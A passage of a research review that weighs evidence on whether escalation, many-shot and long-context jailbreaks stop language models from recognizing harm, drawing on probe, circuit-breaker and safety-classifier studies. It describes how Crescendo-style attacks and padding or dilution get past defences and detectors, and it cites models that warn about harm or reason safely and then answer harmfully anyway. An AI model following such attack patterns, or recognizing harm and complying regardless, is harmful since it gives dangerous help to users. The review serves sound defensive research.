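The two main studies of hidden states in escalation jailbreaks have findings that seem to conflict but could both be true of the same conversation, because the studies measured different tokens in different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model's hidden states represented its harmful answer as more benign when more of the escalating conversation came before it, which suggests that the model failed to recognize the harm. Husieva and Alvarez found that hidden states separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better in later turns, which fits a model that recognizes the harm but answers anyway.

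### Circuit breakers

Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), change the hidden states a model computes while processing harmful text, whereas ordinary refusal training changes what the model writes in reply to a harmful request.

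The training uses two copies of the model and keeps one of them frozen. On harmful examples, it minimizes

L = max(0, cos(h, h′))

where h is a hidden state in the frozen copy and h′ is the matching state in the copy being trained. If h = (3, 4) and h′ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and so is the loss. If training moves h′ to (4, −3), the two states are at right angles and the loss is 0. A second loss keeps the hidden states for harmless examples close to the originals.

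After this training, harmful text produces states that the later layers can't use to continue that text, and the output tends to break down. Sometimes the model starts a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked the circuit-breaker model for a blog post promoting self-harm, it produced repeated words and symbols. It gave ordinary refusals to four other direct requests.

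The researchers ran 20 automated Crescendo attempts for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. The attacks succeeded 64.2 percent of the time on the ordinary model and 54.2 percent with circuit breakers. The defence's developers had reported a 3.8 percent success rate for short attacks, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different attacks and judges. The defence's effect varied a lot by goal. Success fell from 55.6 to 7.1 percent on instructions for a firebomb, but rose from 52.9 to 62.5 percent on an illegal firearm modification.

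Even without a probe, we can infer from the failure of circuit breakers that escalated answers produce different hidden states from harmful answers to direct requests. If the states were the same, the circuit breakers should have disrupted both kinds of answer. The difference must matter to the defence, but it need not be a weaker harmfulness signal.

### One answer, with more and more of the conversation restored

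Bullwinkel and colleagues did not always agree with the automatic judges about what counted as a successful attack. They therefore carried out five attacks on the circuit-breaker model by hand and based their analysis of hidden states on those conversations.

They trained their probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges, using the hidden states of the answer tokens. The probes classified 99.7 percent of test tokens correctly for the ordinary model and 99.9 percent for the circuit-breaker model. These figures may be somewhat too high. The paper describes randomly splitting a dataset of individual tokens, and if the split ignored which answer each token came from, the probes saw parts of the test answers during training.

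The researchers then kept the final answer of each attack fixed and varied the context before it. They started with only the last user message and the answer, then added back earlier exchanges one at a time until the whole conversation was restored. Since the answer's wording stayed the same, any change in its hidden states had to come from the context.

As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probes tended to classify a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. The share usually dropped sharply after they restored just one earlier exchange. The firearm conversation was the exception, possibly because few of the probes' harmful training examples resembled it. With the whole conversation restored, the answer's hidden states were closer to those of harmless answers than harmful ones.

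Bullwinkel and colleagues also replaced the escalating conversation with a direct statement of the attacker's goal and kept the same answer. The share of harmful tokens rose considerably in every case.

One proposed explanation is that each message in a Crescendo attack lacks explicitly harmful content, so the model's hidden states stay in a benign region and it complies. If so, the model is failing to recognize harm. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to write the harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer as benign.

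Another possible explanation is that the probes learned to detect whether an openly harmful request came earlier. Every harmful answer in their training data followed such a request, and hidden states in an answer can carry information about the request. The probes would then score an escalated answer as benign because its context contains no openly harmful request, even if the model represents the answer itself as harmful.

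The experiment also had no harmless conversations for comparison. Restoring several turns of small talk before a harmless answer might lower the probe's score too, so the drop could be a shift, a rotation or a real loss of the signal.

The researchers added turns from the end backwards, so each step brought in older and more innocent material. Their curve compares versions of the context for one answer. It doesn't show whether the signal fades over the course of a conversation, such as whether it was stronger at turn two than at turn five.

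### Does it matter who wrote the earlier turns?

Crescendo builds on the model's own replies, so the model may have treated its final answer as benign because it seemed to have been willing to discuss the subject all along. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by putting the whole conversation up to the final answer into one user message. This removed the markers that identify the earlier replies as the model's own, but the share of harmful tokens barely changed. In this form, every attack except the firearm one (four of five) still worked on the circuit-breaker model. So the model doesn't seem to give its own earlier replies more weight than the same text from a user.

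The content of the model's earlier replies mattered in some conversations. In the one about methamphetamine, for example, the share of harmful tokens rose when the researchers blocked the final answer's attention to those replies. The share changed much less in other conversations, where the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the effect.

### Harmful and harmless conversations side by side

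Husieva and Alvarez adapted the method that Zhao and colleagues had used on short prompts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three automated attacks: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches a harmful goal indirectly, through fictional characters connected with it. X-Teaming plans a strategy before the conversation starts, then carries it out turn by turn.

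The training data came from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. Every attack made 20 attempts per goal, of up to ten turns each. For testing, the researchers selected 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different collection, avoiding any that resembled the training goals.

They computed four difference-of-means directions.

| Direction | Averages compared | Token |
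|---|---|---|
| Short-request | Harmful and harmless goals asked alone | End of request |
| Length control | The same goals asked after harmless filler turns | End of request |
| Escalation | Last user messages of attacks and of harmless conversations | End of request |
| Outcome | Last turns of successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn marker just after the message |

The short-request direction works like a fixed probe, and the escalation direction is a refitted probe. The outcome direction is a proxy for a refusal direction.

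Husieva and Alvarez also varied what the model saw before each reading. It received the full conversation, only the latest message, the original goal after harmless filler turns, or the full conversation combined into a single message.

The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations relatively poorly in early turns. AUROC was much higher in middle and late turns, especially for the escalation direction and for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The short-request direction also generally improved over the conversation. Separation was best in the models' middle and late layers.

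AUROC was generally lower when the models saw only the latest message. This suggests that the models combine information from several turns by the time they finish reading the last one.

Each attack's escalation direction worked best on that attack and moderately well on the others, but the directions had low to moderate cosine similarity, and X-Teaming's was almost at right angles to the other two. A probe refitted on Crescendo conversations could therefore still miss harm in another kind of escalation.

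Husieva and Alvarez conclude that escalation attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

### How far do the two studies conflict?

Much less than their conclusions suggest. The studies differ on almost every point that could affect the result.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | All tokens of the final answer | Last token of the user's message |
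| Probe | Fixed, from single requests and answers | Both fixed and refitted |
| Measure | Share of tokens past a cut-off | Ranking of harmful above harmless (AUROC) |
| What changes | How much earlier conversation comes before one answer | How far the conversation has gone |
| Harmless conversations | None | Yes |
| Attacks | Crescendo | Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming |
| Sample | Five conversations, two versions of one model | 100 training goal pairs with 20 attempts per goal, 50 harmful and 50 harmless test goals, three models |

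Using a fixed cut-off in one analysis and a ranking in another could be enough to produce the apparent conflict. If escalation lowered all the scores, a fixed cut-off could miss every harmful conversation while the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked, stayed at 1. From the same scores, one researcher could report that the model represents the attack as benign and another that it separates the attack perfectly from benign conversations.

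Some evidence suggests that scores fall in this way before the answer begins. *GRAF* (2025) compared harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording and length, and found that the harmful requests' hidden states moved slightly closer to the harmless ones as more of an attack conversation came before them. A shift this small could still leave the two groups well separated.

The choice of token also matters, because a model could register a message as harmful and then represent its own answer as benign. An escalated answer may have a historical or informational tone, for example, which could lower a probe's harmfulness score. This would be the opposite of what *HARC* found in two short jailbreaks, where both the harmfulness and refusal signals were high during the answer. Results from Lampinen and colleagues give a reason to expect the two sides of a conversation to differ. When Gemma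 processed a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, its internal factuality scores swung back and forth as the sides took turns.

The difference between fixed and refitted probes explains only part of the conflict. Refitting helped in Husieva and Alvarez's study, but the direction from short requests also improved in later turns. A fixed direction can therefore still rank conversations usefully at the end of the request. AUROC doesn't show whether a cut-off chosen on short prompts would still work there.

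The studies' results differ on one control, packing the conversation into a single message. This made almost no difference to Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe, but it generally lowered AUROC for Husieva and Alvarez. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe may have changed little because it already classified few of the answer's tokens as harmful in the full conversation, which left little room for a further drop. Another possible explanation is that the boundaries between turns matter more at the end of the user's message than in the answer. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

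Husieva and Alvarez have the stronger evidence on whether information about harm is still present late in an escalation, because they tested more models and attacks, included harmless conversations and took their readings before the model answered. Bullwinkel and colleagues have stronger evidence that methods built on short prompts fail in escalations, since their result about circuit breakers doesn't depend on a probe. The findings are compatible if the model's hidden states still differ between harmful and harmless conversations, but a detector or defence built on short prompts treats the states from harmful conversations as mostly benign.

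*NeuroFilter* (2026), a method for protecting private data held by AI agents, avoids this problem by measuring how the hidden state changes between turns.

### Better separation is not yet recognition

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that attacks do not suppress the harmfulness signal, but their comparison of early and late turns does not establish this. An escalation starts with innocent messages, so its harmfulness scores should at first be close to those of a harmless conversation. The gap would then widen as the attacker's goal emerged, even if the attack weakened the signal. Suppose the gap is 0 at the first turn and 1 at the last, but 4 when the attacker asks for the same thing directly. The signal has grown over the conversation, but it is only a quarter as strong as it would have been without the attack.

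Explaining why attacks succeed also requires comparing successful attacks with failed ones. The published results do not report how well the signal separates harmful from harmless requests in each group. If the signal were strong in failed attacks but weak in successful ones, the combined AUROC could still be high.

Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. Crescendo is designed to move toward an openly forbidden request, so the hidden state at the end of that request could reflect its harmfulness without information from earlier turns. AUROC drops when the conversation history is removed, so explicit wording isn't the whole explanation, but it could still account for much of the rise.

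Messages don't always become more explicit, however. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had three open models talk to copies of themselves that played a persistent attacker. The models gave safe answers 85 to 100 percent of the time at first, but 38 to 61 percent by their sixth answer and 15 to 44 percent by their fifty-first, even as a safety classifier generally rated a growing share of the attacker's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a message the classifier rates as safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

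Differences in wording could also separate the conversations without any representation of harm. Husieva and Alvarez used topic-matched pairs of goals for training but not for testing. The harmless test goals included finding the entry fee for the Grand Canyon and learning how to cook a turkey, while the harmful ones included financial fraud and threats. The attacks may also have a recognizable style. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a classifier based on counts of short word sequences flagged all 500 artificial escalations, usually by the second of five turns. Those conversations followed a fixed template, which made them unusually easy to recognize, but the result shows that an escalation's phrasing can reveal it before the harmful request appears.

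A better comparison would use harmless conversations that also escalate in small steps from a general question to a detailed request.

### The choice of harmless conversations

The effect of the comparison group can be very large, as Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found with a detector called GradSafe. This detector adds the reply "Sure" to a piece of text and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For openly harmful prompts, the required changes to a small set of weights tend to point the same way. The score for a text x is

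S(x) = cos(g(x), g_harmful)

where g(x) is the gradient for x, meaning the direction of change in those weights, and g_harmful is the average gradient for known harmful prompts. Like a fixed probe, the detector compares new text with a pattern learned from short prompts.

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to Llama-3.1-8B using only the user's messages. They scored the messages one at a time or in overlapping groups of three and kept the highest score in each conversation. They also scored all the messages together. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

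| Attacks | Harmless conversations | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | Synthetic | Not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 537 written by people | Real | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | Real | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The synthetic conversations were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel. The real ones came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs that includes role-play, sensitive topics and some jailbreak attempts. Switching from the synthetic conversations to the real ones, with nothing else changed, cut the three-message AUROC from 0.98 to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7 percent of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9 percent of the real ones. Husieva and Alvarez also used harmless conversations generated for the study, so the separation they reported might be weaker against real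 ones.

For Crescendo, an AUROC of 0.31 means that successful attacks usually scored as less harmful than ordinary conversations. But GradSafe never saw the assistant's replies, which often supply the context that makes the last message in an escalation harmful. The low score therefore seems to support Bullwinkel and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the model would miss the harm in the full conversation. Husieva and Alvarez also found weaker separation when they removed the history. GradSafe may also track refusal more than harmfulness, because it measures how the weights would have to change for the model to agree.

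In Sheta and colleagues' results, the classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of only 0.14 on successful Crescendo attacks when it scored one message at a time. The most suspicious message in a successful attack therefore tended to look less harmful to the classifier than the most suspicious message in a real conversation. This is evidence against the idea that successful attacks end in blatant requests. Length may explain part of the gap, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a suspicious message. Successful attacks averaged about three user messages, while 1,260 of the 2,000 real conversations had more than three.

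Refitting GradSafe on multi-turn attacks did not improve it. The new reference pattern had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original, although this test used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. GradSafe also did little better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.59 on the human-written attacks.

### What happens to refusal?

A model can disregard harmfulness only if its harmfulness signal survives while refusal fails. Husieva and Alvarez found that their harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the outcome direction, and they took this as evidence that harmfulness and refusal remain partly separate during an escalation. This is the weakest part of their case because the outcome direction may have little to do with refusal.

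An attack counted as successful if its final answer scored at least 0.5 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. A failed attack could therefore end in a vague or useless answer without a refusal. Some goals are also easier to achieve than others, so the direction may partly encode the subject of the conversation.

Conversation length could also be a confound. The Crescendo software that *PsychoPass* (2026) used ends an attack as soon as it succeeds and counts it as a failure only when it runs out of turns. Sheta and colleagues allowed up to ten turns in their Crescendo runs, but the successful ones averaged only 3.1 user messages. If Husieva and Alvarez's attacks stopped the same way, their outcome direction would partly separate short conversations from long ones.

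They also took the reading at the marker right after the user's message, whereas Zhao and colleagues read refusal at the last template token before the reply. Nearby tokens can mix the two signals.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within about 0.03 of zero. The cosine between the harmfulness and outcome directions would therefore be low even if the outcome direction were mostly noise.

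Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, used Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction to measure refusal in Llama-3-8B during a role-based escalation attack. In the last layer, the refusal score was 2.35 when the harmful request was asked directly, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

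About 94 percent of the drop in refusal score had happened by the end of the first turn, although Li and colleagues describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. By then, the attack had softened the request and put it into a role-play, so much of the drop may come from the new wording. Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing naturally have low refusal scores. The low scores during the attack could therefore mean that the model no longer recognized the harm, or that it recognized the harm but the signal no longer led to refusal.

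In the same study, Li and colleagues kept the final message fixed and edited the turns before it. The model complied less often when they reordered the turns, even though the content was the same. It also complied less often when they removed earlier turns or inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation. The earlier turns therefore help cause the model to comply.

Reasoning models sometimes write safe reasoning and then give a harmful reply. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) found this in 2.4 to 13.8 percent of turns, depending on the model and what it was told about monitoring.

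None of these studies changed the harmfulness signal during an escalation to see whether the answer changed. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that their results are correlational, and Li and colleagues' edits to the history could have affected harmfulness, refusal or both. The hidden state at the end of a late message may contain enough information to identify a harmful conversation, but it is unclear whether the model uses that information when it answers.

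## Does length alone weaken recognition or refusal?

A long jailbreak adds both harmful content and length, so length alone could account for part of its effect. Kim and colleagues found that harmless filler could help an attack as much as harmful examples did, but the prompts in their main experiments also opened with a malicious instruction. When other researchers added padding without such an instruction, some models refused more often and others less often. Harmful passages are harder to detect in long text, mainly because they make up a smaller share of it. Pressure from an attacker can work much faster than padding. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, it worked within six answers.

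### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. It used simulated tools and tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of both harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, and harmless ones. Each task came with detailed instructions and a hint about the first tool to call, so that any failures would come mostly from the padding.

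The researchers added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. The table shows the results when random tokens followed the task description.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
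| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. Hadeliya and colleagues report a rate of about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens in their summary, but describe it as half the original 80 percent in their results. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose, but not steadily, and was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

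These refusal rates alone are weak evidence about safety. Grok scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean it gave more harmful help. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but it also lost much of its ability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and they couldn't rule out safety filters run by the companies providing access to the models.

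If these models process text in order, like the open models described earlier, padding after a task can't change the harmfulness signal at the task's own words. It could only change how later tokens use that signal, or affect the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the signal.

Padding before the task can change those hidden states, but GPT-4.1-nano and Grok both lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the task description is then closer to the point where the agent starts work. A many-shot jailbreak also puts the request last, so distance from the request probably doesn't explain why it works.

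The kind of padding also mattered at the same length. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. The scores measure how much of the task the agent completed, which depends on both its ability and its willingness.

A small share of refusals came only after the agent had called at least one tool. These delayed refusals became relatively more common as the padding grew longer, especially for Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts may weaken early detection of harm, so the model reacts only after it has begun the task.

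### Related documents do more damage than unrelated ones

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 chat models of the GPT-4o generation on 1,543 risky instructions, each paired with a document on the same subject. The documents averaged about 5,400 words. Every model gave fewer safe responses with the document than without it. Llama-3.1-8B's safe response rate fell from 74.2 to 13.4 percent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 89.9 to 77.7 percent.

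The scoring exaggerates these drops. With a document, each model answered twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's two answers were independent and each was safe 89.9 percent of the time, both would be safe in 80.8 percent of cases, so the scoring could account for most of its drop. The same calculation gives 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, far above the 13.4 percent it scored.

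To separate the effect of content from that of length, Lu and colleagues paired 400 instructions with random words, an unrelated document or a related document, all of the same length. The four models tested were least safe with the related document and about equally safe with the other two. The related document could supply material for a harmful answer or make the instruction seem more legitimate, so a drop in safety with related documents need not come from length.

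In tests that varied the length of related text, Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text got longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, then changed little as more were added. For these two models, the presence of related text seems to have mattered more than its length.

### Can models find harmful passages in long text?

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave models a numbered list of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. This task measures recognition separately from refusal, because the models only had to identify harmful sentences, not decide whether to help with a request.

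The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Most lists had 600 to 6,000 tokens, though Qwen and Mistral also received lists of up to 30,000. The researchers varied the length of the list, the share of harmful sentences and the position of those sentences, and repeated each combination 128 times with different sentences.

When Llama classified sentences one at a time, it caught 89 percent of the hateful ones and 98 percent of the toxic ones. But it also raised many false alarms, flagging 71 percent of the sentences in the hate speech collection when only 38 percent were hateful.

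When the models judged sentences in long lists instead of one at a time, they flagged a share closer to the actual share of harmful sentences but caught fewer of the harmful ones. Detection got worse as the lists grew. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list gives a model a better idea of how many sentences are harmful but not enough information about which ones.

The models had the best balance between catching harmful sentences and leaving harmless ones unflagged when about a quarter of the list was harmful. When half was harmful, they caught more of the harmful sentences but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones.

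The researchers also kept the number of harmful sentences fixed while adding harmless ones. The models then missed more of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. That share would fall even if the models' judgment stayed the same. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. With ten of each, it flags nine harmful sentences and one harmless one, so 90 percent of its flags are correct. With ten harmful sentences and 190 harmless ones, it flags nine harmful and 19 harmless, so only 32 percent of its flags are correct. The increase in missed sentences is therefore better evidence that recognition weakened.

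In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally detected harmful sentences best at the beginning and worst at the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three collections. The models also detected openly harmful sentences more easily than those that only implied harm.

These results may overstate the loss of recognition, because listing the right sentence numbers also gets harder as the list grows. A useful control would be to have the same models pick out sentences with some neutral property, such as a mention of food. In one way, though, the task may be easier than ordinary use, because the model is told to look for harm.

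### Dilution or length?

Adding harmless text to a prompt makes it longer and reduces the share of it that is harmful. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these effects in 15 safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. They tested both a harmful passage surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text and, separately, the harmful passage repeated to fill the same length. The table gives the average share of harmful texts that the classifiers caught.

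| Rest of the text | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Length alone therefore reduced recognition of harmful texts by about 18 percentage points, compared with 51 when the harmful passage was also diluted. The classifiers recognized harmless texts about as well at both lengths, so they were not simply guessing more at random.

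One likely reason is that a model's attention weights must add up to 1. If a passage has h tokens that each receive a raw weight a, and the other n tokens each receive a raw weight b, the passage's share of attention is

share = ha / (ha + nb)

If a harmful passage has 20 tokens with a raw attention weight of 10 each, and every other token has a weight of 1, the passage receives 50 percent of the attention when there are 200 other tokens but only 1 percent when there are 20,000. The measured drop was smaller in six classifiers that Chen, Wu and Hu examined closely, where attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew 128-fold.

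This loss of attention seems to contribute to the missed harm. Strengthening attention to the harmful passage in a small set of attention heads raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. Showing the classifiers only the harmful passage helped much more, raising detection from 47.8 to 70.2 percent.

The six classifiers' detection of many-shot jailbreaks also fell, from 93.3 percent at the shortest length to 39.4 percent at the longest. Dilution is a poor explanation for this drop because harmful examples fill most of the prompt. Some of the drop came from failures to follow the output format. One classifier gave unusable outputs for 88 percent of the many-shot prompts because the examples disrupted its answers. Safety classifiers are also trained differently from chat models, so their results can't show how a chat model would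 represent the final request.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims. The text stated the aim outright in one condition, while in three others the model had to combine scattered pieces of information to infer it. The final question was always neutral, and the surrounding text came from books. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

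The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Inferred, easiest condition | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Inferred, middle condition | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Inferred, hardest condition | 52 | 40 | 40 |

An automatic judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted every score below 5 as safe. These figures are therefore not refusal rates, because an incomplete answer, or one with prohibited content that didn't fully serve the harmful aim, could also count as safe.

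Having to infer a request's aim lowered models' safe-response rate much more than added length did. With no added text, the rate was 48 percentage points lower in the hardest condition than when the aim was stated. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 12 points in the hardest condition, compared with 5 points when the aim was stated. Most of the decline from added length occurred by 16,000 tokens.

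A many-shot jailbreak is closer to the stated condition. Adding 64,000 tokens of harmless text did little to make most of these models fulfil a stated harmful request, so length alone probably can't explain why many-shot jailbreaks work. An escalation is more like the inferred conditions, but Fu and colleagues used a single message, so there were no earlier turns in which the assistant had begun to cooperate.

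Some models didn't follow the average pattern.

| Model and condition | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, stated outright | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hardest inferred | 93 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2, hardest inferred | 92 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, hardest inferred | 29 | 61 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardest inferred | 9 | 30 | 36 |

Length can greatly weaken safety even when the harmful aim is explicit, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer in the hardest condition as the text grew. They may have become better at refusing or worse at combining the pieces, which would also make them appear safer because an incomplete answer counts as safe.

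### Reconstructing an aim and judging it

To test whether models could still combine the pieces, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones from similar fields. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95 to 100 percent of the harmless aims at every length of added text. But with 64,000 tokens added, Gemini 3 Flash gave safe responses in only 2 to 14 percent of cases with harmful aims.

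The position of the pieces didn't explain the low safety rates either, since GPT-OSS-120B was about equally safe whether they appeared near the beginning, middle or end. The distance between them did matter for this model. At 16,000 tokens, it responded safely 79.0 percent of the time when the pieces were side by side and 58.3 percent when they were spread throughout the text. Length still had some effect, because even with the pieces side by side, the rate had fallen from 92.3 percent at 1,000 tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, spacing made little difference on average.

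Fu and colleagues conclude from these results that difficulty in finding and combining information can't fully explain the unsafe answers. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the models recognized the harm and disregarded it. To refuse because an inferred aim is harmful, a model has to find the pieces, combine them, judge the result harmful and act on that judgment. The test with harmless aims covers only the first two steps, so it can't separate a failure to judge the result harmful (recognition failure) from a failure to act on that judgment (disregard).

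A model can also write a correct answer without assessing what the answer is for. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's success with harmless aims doesn't show how it processes each harmful one.

### How often did the models notice the harm?

Some evidence comes from the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B writes before it answers. Fu and colleagues examined its responses to requests whose aims had to be inferred from 16,000-token contexts. They sorted the responses by whether the model answered safely, failed to identify the harm, or warned about the harm but answered anyway.

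| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning length | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model failed to identify the harm in 78 percent of its unsafe responses. At medium and high effort, this share was a little over half. Judging by the written reasoning, the model more often failed to recognize harm than recognized it and failed to refuse.

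The model may have registered the harm in its hidden states without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which averaged only about 50 words at low effort. A warning is better evidence of recognition, but it doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm before it began to comply.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced these categories in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* and found nearly the opposite balance. They studied reasoning models on WildJailbreak. In nearly 80 percent of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model first identified the harm and then overrode that judgment. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7 percent. Most often, the model added a warning and answered anyway. The next most common pattern was reinterpreting the request as innocent.

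The results may differ because Mao and colleagues used prompts in which the harm was easier to identify, whereas Fu and colleagues made the model infer it. The two studies also used different models and amounts of reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that every long-context failure has the same explanation.

More reasoning also reduced the effect of length. With low effort, GPT-OSS-120B's safe-response rate when it had to infer a request's harmful aim fell from 72 percent without added text to 12 percent at 64,000 tokens. With high effort, it fell only from 92 to 63 percent. The model could therefore still use information in the long context to avoid many harmful answers, but at low effort it often didn't. Extra reasoning could help the model recognize the harm, or give it more chance to act on a judgment it had already made.

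Fu and colleagues also tested a reminder to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. It raised average safe-response rates from 68 to 97 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, from 20 to 76 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 78 to 99 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless but sensitive requests, and GPT-5.2's refusal rate on these rose from 2.3 to 13.3 percent. This added caution can't explain most of the improvement, and GPT-4.1 improved without refusing more harmless requests. The models could evidently recognize many of the inferred aims as harmful when prompted to check, but they may not have made that judgment without the reminder.

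## Do models call a request harmful when asked after they have complied?

Models often call a request harmful even though they answer it, but the rate varies widely with the model and the attack. Nearly all the evidence comes from short prompts or from models whose weights researchers had altered. Few researchers have asked a model whether a request is harmful within a jailbroken conversation, and the closest test used short jailbreaks. The evidence for many-shot and escalation jailbreaks is therefore indirect.

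### Where and when to ask

Self-classification tests differ in what the model can see when it gets the question.

| What the model sees | When the question comes | What a correct "yes" can show |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | In a fresh context | The model can judge such requests in general |
| A transcript of the jailbreak | In a fresh context | The model can judge the conversation as an outside reader |
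| The jailbroken conversation up to the harmful request | In place of the answer | The model can still judge the request at that point |
| The jailbroken conversation and the harmful answer | After the model complies | The model can judge the request or its own answer after complying |

We can test whether a model still recognizes a harmful request late in a jailbreak only by asking it in the same context. If a model refuses a request sent by itself, it will probably also call the request harmful in a fresh context, but that doesn't show whether it can still do so after 200 harmful examples. A fresh context can also underestimate recognition when a conversation escalates gradually, because the last message may look harmless without the earlier turns.

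A researcher can ask before the model complies by copying the conversation through the harmful request and adding the question there instead of letting the model answer. Because the question comes after the request, the hidden states at the request's tokens are the same as in the original conversation, where the model complied. Placing an instruction to classify before the request would change them.

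When the question comes after a harmful answer, the model can recognize the harm from that answer. In two of the short jailbreaks that *HARC* measured, the harmfulness signal was strong during the answer, and in one of them it had been low beforehand. A model that misread a request could therefore still call it harmful afterwards. If the question is whether the answer was harmful, "no" may be correct even for a harmful request, because a useless answer may do no harm.

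### Asking inside a jailbroken conversation

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used three short attack templates to make Llama-3.1-8B give instructions for 50 dangerous actions that it normally refuses to explain. They sampled answers until an automatic judge found a successful jailbreak, and dropped the few cases in which ten attempts failed.

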